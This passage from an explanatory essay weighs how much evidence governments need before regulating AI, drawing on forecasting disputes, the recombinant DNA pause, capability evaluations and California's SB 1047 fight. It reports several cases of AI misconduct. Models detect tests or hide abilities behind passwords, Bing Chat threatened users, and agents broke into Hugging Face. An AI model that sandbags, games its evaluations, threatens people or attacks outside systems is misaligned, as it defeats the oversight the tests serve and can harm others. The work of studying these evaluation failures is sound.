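Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record makes a forecaster credible about AI extinction, which they see as remote from anything forecasters have been tested on. Being good at predicting elections, for example, would not make someone credible about an alien landing. They also argue that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

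Those figures are so large because only one question in a hundred in the example has a true probability below 1 percent, and even on those the two forecasters differ by less than a percentage point. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose each event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and the cautious forecaster gives each one 1 percent. After 300 independent events, most likely none will have happened. If the cautious forecaster were right, the chance of that would be only about 5 percent. So organisers could detect exaggerated tail risks by asking hundreds of questions about unlikely events, but they would still have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to AI.

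The objection is also political. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "a forecaster felt it was 10 percent" is not one. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, for which a record of success would be real evidence.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one when they decide. Suppose a measure costing $1 billion would certainly prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. A government that rejects the measure only because of its cost is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 10,000. Price makes this point about risk management in general, where the probabilities are often disputed and come from experts' rough judgement. When a choice cannot be put off, "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials".

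Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on a judgement about extinction risk when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk were high.

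Disputed forecasts can still be useful. Clancy used forecasts from the tournament to examine whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also lets people engineer deadly viruses sooner. For disasters that civilisation would survive, the benefits of science outweigh the harm under both the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts. For extinction, the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk about 140 times the superforecasters', and the answer can depend on which group is right and how much one values the distant future.

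Probabilities also make it easier to hold people to account. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of Metaculus, argues that numbers let others track who has predicted AI progress well. Someone who says only that AI "could be dangerous" can never be shown to be wrong. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether AI passes a certain test by a certain date, can be scored, and so can conditional forecasts if their conditions come true. But such scoring can't test the probability of extinction itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to that number largely stands.

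### Signs of a weak elicitation

A forecast of a vaguely defined event is nearly meaningless. More than 1,300 people contributed to a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's detailed criteria defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96 percent but thought this definition too weak to matter for policy. For "artificial general intelligence", the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it existed. That question has a clear answer, but it required forecasters to predict Bostrom's opinion rather than the state of AI itself.

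Experts' probabilities of catastrophe also deserve less trust if the experts haven't answered any questions that someone can score. Most experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated about their own fields, so an untested panel probably is too. Averaging more answers may not fix this. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single best guesses are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme answers can dominate the average however many people take part.

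The choice of experts can largely determine the result. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. This could have raised the experts' estimates, although the more worried group's forecasts of AI progress were more accurate.

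Finally, a precise figure may depend mostly on how the question was asked. In a survey of the public for the same project, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody has measured it. Their answers varied widely even with identical wording. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI was 3 percent, but a quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less and another quarter gave 12 percent or more.

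## Testing the technology before harm occurs

People who disagree about the risk of a catastrophe often disagree about one step that would lead to it, and researchers can sometimes test that step safely. Biologists did this in the 1970s, when some of them feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer. Before releasing a new model, AI companies now check whether it can help with dangerous tasks. Such tests can raise or lower concern before anyone is hurt, but a harmless result is reassuring only if the test would have detected the danger.

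### The pause on gene splicing

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s they learned to insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object that the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

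Some batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, so there were already data on people exposed to the virus. By 1973, data on several million people who had received the vaccine suggested no change in cancer rates (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). But none of those people had carried gut bacteria containing the virus's DNA, so the data did not address Pollack's objection.

In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The group acknowledged that nobody had shown these experiments to be dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted to resume most of the work with safeguards.

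The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of laboratory security. The lowest level was an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest level, scientists worked through gloves fitted into airtight cabinets. The rules also required bacterial strains that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

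These rules made it harder to find out whether the danger was real because they restricted the experiments that could have shown it. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, later wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". When NIH planned its own risk experiment, opponents sued to stop it. A court refused to block the experiment in March 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

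### Putting a tumour virus into bacteria

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the experiment. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents. Their team inserted its complete DNA into a weakened form of K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice. They then looked for antibodies, which would show that a mouse had been infected. Using a whole virus and its natural host made infection as likely as possible, so a negative result would also be reassuring about less dangerous DNA.

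None of the mice that ate the bacteria became infected. Injecting viral DNA in certain forms, such as two copies joined end to end, infected some mice, but far less readily than the virus itself did.

The same team also tested the viral DNA without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. A typical infecting dose of injected DNA was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, roughly a thousand times that dose or more, did not become infected. The injections showed that the DNA was active and that the test could detect an infection. Without them, damaged DNA might have explained why the mice that ate it stayed healthy.

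NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, before the team published its main results in *Science* the following March. Experts at a workshop in June 1977 had already agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. The experiments probably did more to support the later rule changes, which came about every three months and exempted many more kinds of work. Talbot credits NIH's risk experiments with only part of the scientific support for relaxing the rules.

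Much of the reassurance therefore came from what infectious disease specialists already knew. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted these specialists. Asking people in the right field can be cheaper than running an experiment, though an experiment is more likely to persuade people who distrust the experts.

Some critics thought the experiment was designed to reassure. The environmental magazine Grist reports the historian Susan Wright's criticism of the planning, including one scientist's remark that "it's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another scientist said that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but was the wrong direction politically. Grist also writes that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results, though the claim about publication is hard to reconcile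 with the papers in *Science*. The criticism that the experiment was designed to reassure is partly fair, because it tested only one virus in one weakened strain and so could not rule out harm from, say, a toxin gene in a hardier bacterium.

The later record has supported the reassuring view. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. By the rule of three, 3 million harmless clones would put the average risk below about 1 in a million per clone. That average is much weaker evidence about the riskiest clones, because the rules had kept them rare. In 1981, an office that advised Congress on technology also found that the early fears were mostly ill-founded but that the methods were not "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

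The caution probably delayed research only modestly. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules set it back by two or three years at most.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something that would make serious harm possible. Testers might give a model a copy of a computer network to break into, or ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The result is a success rate under test conditions. It does not measure how many people would want to misuse the model or whether its safeguards would stop them.

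A company usually sets a threshold by starting with a catastrophe and working backwards to the abilities an AI system would need to contribute to it. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reached the "high" level if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and the "critical" level if it could open new ones. For hacking, one sign of the critical level was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

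Under the 2025 framework, a model at the high level needed safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needed them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful hacking abilities.

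OpenAI decided to restrict the product because of what it could do, without waiting for it to harm anyone. But the company had described the threshold in words, so someone there had to judge which test results crossed it. Axios also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a financial interest in the outcome of such judgements.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

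Testing an AI model alone for biological weapons risk leaves out the person who would have to do the physical work. Researchers can include that person by running a trial that compares novices with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and half could use only the internet. Over several weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

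Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but even that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

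When every step of a task must succeed, small advantages at each step can compound. Raising a novice's chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 70 percent would raise the chance of completing all five from 3 to 17 percent. A trial can therefore show little difference in how many people finish the task even when AI is already helping them with individual steps.

The trial is still good evidence that a high test score can overstate practical danger. An OpenAI model outscored most expert virologists on a test, but models of about the same age did not visibly help novices finish the work in the trial. Those models are now more than a year old, so the trial does not put an upper limit on how much current models would help.

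### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model that almost always behaves well can also be dangerous. A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions a day. By the rule of three, a thousand queries without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3 million failures in every billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to learn more from the same thousand queries. A language model generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first try, even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other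 has a 1 in a billion chance.

The method starts by measuring this probability for every test query and keeping the ten highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics that analysts also use for the largest wars suggests that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest values and extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

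Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 1,000,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The formula assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the remaining number of zeros by a third.

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
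|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the thousand queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in every 15 tries.

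Small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The same fitted curve can be used to estimate this total risk.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 percent of the time. The share rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

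The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Most were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these misses probably concerned extremely small probabilities, where even a huge relative error makes little practical difference. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

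Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and counted any that contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases. It also did better than the simpler method again on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do when acting freely.

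The method's main assumption is that queries after release will resemble those in the test. Ordinary users' queries may be similar, but attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach. The method also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and it relies on only ten queries, so one unusual query can change the forecast greatly. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries, but nobody has checked them for a millionfold increase, such as from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones. The team suggests repeating the forecast with real queries after release to see whether the worst cases are getting closer to failure.

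### How a test can miss a danger

A model may fail a test because the testers did not give it enough time, tools or attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Allowing too few attempts is a serious problem in tests of hacking, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Testers can check their methods by planting an ability in a model and seeing whether they find it, much as the NIH team used injections to confirm that its mice could be infected. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough, which suggests that testers who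 only ask questions may underestimate a model.

A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a document on the model's abilities and risks, that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of one set of simulated conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model's behaviour became somewhat worse in some cases. The problem persists, since GPT-6 Astra usually described its results in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations as fabricated.

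Tests usually give stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-protected system has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might lack the ability, might have had too few attempts, or might not have used an ability it has.

Even when a model clearly succeeds at a dangerous task in a test, the result does not show how much harm will follow, because a company that finds the ability first can add safeguards, limit who uses the model and give likely targets time to prepare.

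### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. People trust these methods largely because experts have tried to break them for years and failed. These failed attempts are also a kind of clean record, in which exposure means how many attempts there were and how skilled they were.

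On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical flaws that "have always existed". The flawed methods had been in use for years, and a count of losses would have given no reason to replace them.

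The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

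Outsiders cannot yet repeat the work, although Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. An earlier finding was easier to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. According to a post on a cryptography blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could confirm such an attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The same Anthropic researchers also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claims of that kind are harder to check, according to the post, because even a computer-checked proof depends on experts having stated the right theorem.

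Neither of the July attacks affected a system in use. HAWK was still a candidate standard, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Experts had reviewed it for two years before one researcher and an AI model broke it, which took about 60 hours of the model's work and cost roughly $100,000. A quick test would probably have missed the weakness and made the model seem less capable than it was.

HAWK's two years of review provided evidence of its strength against the people and tools that reviewed it, but much weaker evidence about what a new AI model could do. The same applies to older ciphers with far longer records, so Anthropic and OpenAI test each model's ability to break cryptography before release, while there is still time to replace any cryptography it can break.

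## How much evidence to require before acting

After finding weaknesses in existing cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to newer standards without waiting for an attack. The choice was easy because switching early is a small burden compared with a breach. Strict rules on AI could be far more burdensome, and people disagree about how real the danger is, so governments have to decide how much evidence to require before imposing them.

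### What each mistake would cost

A government can restrict a technology that would have been harmless, or fail to restrict one that turns out to be dangerous. How much evidence it should require before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. An airline grounds a plane on a much weaker suspicion of a fault, because a delay does little harm compared with a crash.

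Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the precaution is worth its cost on average when the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. If the precaution works only half the time, the chance must be above 2 percent. A government that waited until it was 95 percent sure the disaster would happen would be acting as if the precaution cost almost as much as the disaster.

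Governments can also wait for a first serious incident and act then. Let $p$ be the chance that the technology is dangerous, $C$ the cost of the precaution, $L$ the loss in a disaster and $S$ the damage from a small first incident. Let $w$ be the chance that the first incident, if the technology is dangerous, comes early enough and is small enough to allow a response. Acting now costs $C$. The expected cost of waiting is

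$$p\,[\,w(S+C) + (1-w)L\,].$$

With a 5 percent chance of danger and $20 billion of damage from a small incident, the results are:

| Chance of a useful warning | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| 82.5% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 70% | $16 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $26 billion | $10 billion |
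| 0% | $50 billion | $10 billion |

Waiting is better than acting only if the chance of a useful warning is above 82.5 percent. For someone who puts the danger at 20 percent, waiting is better only if they are about 98 percent sure of a useful warning. If the danger is only 1 percent likely, or the precaution costs $50 billion, waiting is no worse than acting even with no chance of a warning. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about whether to wait if they expect different kinds of first incident.

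An early incident also helps only if people act on it. Babcock & Wilcox did not act on the Davis-Besse warning in the eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Many opponents objected that no such harm had occurred. In an August letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), their senior member, Zoe Lofgren, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She wanted legislators to concentrate on demonstrable harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the technology industry group NetChoice and its allies called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical".

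This was true of the harm record, but the record was short. ChatGPT had been public for about twenty months, and by the rule of three, twenty months without a catastrophe rule out only a risk above about 15 percent a month. The bill's supporters were also worried about later, more capable models. The Nation (2024) pointed out that nobody claimed to have seen mass casualties, and that even companies opposing the bill said their most powerful models might soon pose such risks. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it did not require developers to get a licence.

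Lofgren's better objection was to the remedy. Someone can believe in the danger and still doubt that a particular law would reduce it. The bill based developers' liability on future guidance about testing, but there were no standard tests that would let a developer confirm that its model could not cause a "critical harm."

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any solution needed to draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Such an analysis would rely on measured trends, which an assessor can collect before anyone dies. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used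 in high-risk settings. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a press release from California Senate District 11 that it was "patently absurd" to imply the bill had no basis in empirical evidence.

### The argument about "evidence-based" policy

The same month, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because major legislation written without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also called for a plan for which policies would suit which future conditions, and for more research into *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

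The news site Transformer noticed that many people making such calls doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. It suggested that their unstated message was that policymakers should ignore catastrophic risks until there was more evidence of them.

Casper and colleagues replied that demanding evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional decisions that led to it. A rule requiring such reports would produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to postpone the rule.

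They also compared calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. Five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta, which the original article should have disclosed but did not. Those ties do not make the argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking was killing people, and the industry tried to cast doubt on it. There is no similar record of deaths from AI catastrophes that companies could dispute.

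The two groups disagreed less than their tone suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted more transparency, and Casper and colleagues mainly criticized people who would delay transparency rules. Neither position settles what to do about a law like SB 1047, which went beyond disclosure to require safeguards and create liability, but did not require licensing. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues later wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as rely on it, and suggested that disagreement among experts could itself be a reason to speed up the search for evidence.

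After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, which became the 2025 California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count theory, modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. They use the example of nuclear weapons to show that strong evidence can exist without a record of harm. They also argue that outsiders should check what an industry knows, citing oil companies whose internal studies described the risks of climate change.

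A broader definition of evidence does not determine how much evidence is enough. For example, a simulation of an AI system may rest on untested assumptions. The California report neither supports nor opposes any particular bill, but a legislator who accepts it can no longer dismiss a risk only because nobody has died.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma" because early measures may not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warns that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI's abilities improved suddenly and the risks grew with them.

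In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei relates this old problem to the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules are easy to change early on, but nobody knows which ones to write. By the time people know more, companies and customers have come to depend on the technology.

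Rapid technical progress makes this worse. If companies release a much better model every six months and a law takes three years to pass, a law that responds to today's models will take effect six generations later. A warning that comes a year before a catastrophe would help a company that can change its product in a week, but not a legislature that needs three years. In the worked example, a slower government should therefore assume a lower $w$.

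The dilemma is much milder when a government can easily reverse its precaution. An unnecessary temporary limit causes some delay, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. But temporary rules can outlast their purpose, because people who benefit from them may lobby to keep them.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

In their paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb, Read and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the narrow class of actions that might cause irreversible harm on a global scale. Under this rule, people should not take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who want to take it must supply the proof. Taleb and his colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for harm that stays local, such as harm from small-scale nuclear power, but apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and reproduce.

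One argument for acting before there is strong evidence of harm is that small risks of ruin add up. An activity with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each time has a 63 percent chance of causing it within 1,000 repetitions and a 99 percent chance within 5,000. The benefits of earlier repetitions can't make up for ruin, because nobody can continue after it.

Price's principle of "big bang, low bar" is more moderate than the rule Taleb and colleagues propose, under which a plausible risk of ruin is enough to stop an activity. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In the first calculation above, the bar was 1 percent for a $1 trillion disaster, so it would be 0.1 percent for a $10 trillion disaster. His argument is about which dangers deserve attention, and it allows a cheap response to a small risk.

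One objection is that such caution has no limit. Nobody can prove with near-certainty that a new AI system is safe, because no theory sets a bound on what it could do, so the strict rule may amount to a ban on new AI systems. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as a plausible danger. Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996 without a global disaster. Thirty years of this is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe, but the rule would be just as strict after three hundred. Evidence about the mechanism can limit caution, as it did for the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

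Caution can also lead to deaths by delaying benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 8,000. A much smaller reduction would be enough if we also counted future generations, but people who doubt that a delay reduces the risk at all would still reject it.

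The most difficult objection is that precautions create their own risks. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Newsom worried that rules for the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. If acting now in the worked example added a 1 percent chance of the same $1 trillion disaster, perhaps because a less careful developer took the lead, the expected cost of acting would double to $20 billion. Waiting would then be the better choice if the chance of a useful warning exceeded 62 percent, down from 82.5 percent.

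If acting and not acting both carry some risk of ruin, a rule against any such risk forbids both, so the assessor still has to compare the two risks. Strict precaution can also prevent researchers from gathering evidence, as the early rules on gene splicing did.

### Buying evidence before committing

A government can gather better information before it decides whether to impose strict rules or wait. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help produce this information, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do considerably more to meet them.

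The cheapest such measure is disclosure, which means that companies publish how they test their models, what they find and what safeguards they use, and report serious incidents. If disclosure costs $1 billion and raises the chance of a useful warning from 70 to 90 percent in the worked example, the expected cost of waiting falls from $16 billion to $7.4 billion, including the cost of disclosure. Waiting then becomes a better choice than acting at once for $10 billion. But disclosure has this effect only if somebody reads the reports and has the power to respond.

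Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic supported disclosure laws first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the worst dangers. In 2025 Anthropic backed California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. This reasoning holds even if a company supports mild rules because they burden it little.

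Another measure, outside testing, addresses the problem of companies evaluating their own work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework with the same title as the essay, would require developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer. The framework also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

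Governments can also write rules that apply only when a capability evaluation shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If no model crosses it, the rules cost almost nothing beyond the testing. In the worked example with a 70 percent chance of a useful warning, suppose a test detects 90 percent of dangerous technologies and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless ones. A government that pays for the $10 billion precaution only after a positive result has an expected cost of about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for acting regardless and $16 billion for waiting.

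That advantage disappears if the test misses more than about 55 percent of dangerous technologies, because acting regardless of the result then costs less. The test could miss that many if AI models detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability. A government that relies on such rules should therefore spend money on checking the tests.

Many existing rules are triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model, because regulators can measure it easily. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as Newsom objected, and dangerous models will probably need less of it over time. Anthropic's framework calls for reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing them with ones based on capabilities.

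### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He acknowledged that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argued that more capable agents with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

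If Amodei is right, this was the early, small incident that people who favour waiting hope for. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is only a judgement, but the incident shows that agents will attack outsiders under some conditions, which nobody could have learned from a casualty count.

Amodei also explained why a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Today's models show many of the relevant faults. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people can learn during it.

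In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
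- The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period would give evaluators time to study a model before it helped build its successor. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

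David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, custom models businesses use. This burden is real, and its size depends on where the law sets its thresholds. Exempting small models would reduce it, but as Newsom pointed out, some of them may also become dangerous.

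Others distrust the source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter on the same subject, Karpf (2026) argued that monitors inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this because it would let the government block models, but it is still only a proposal. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary agreement the companies had signed at the White House.

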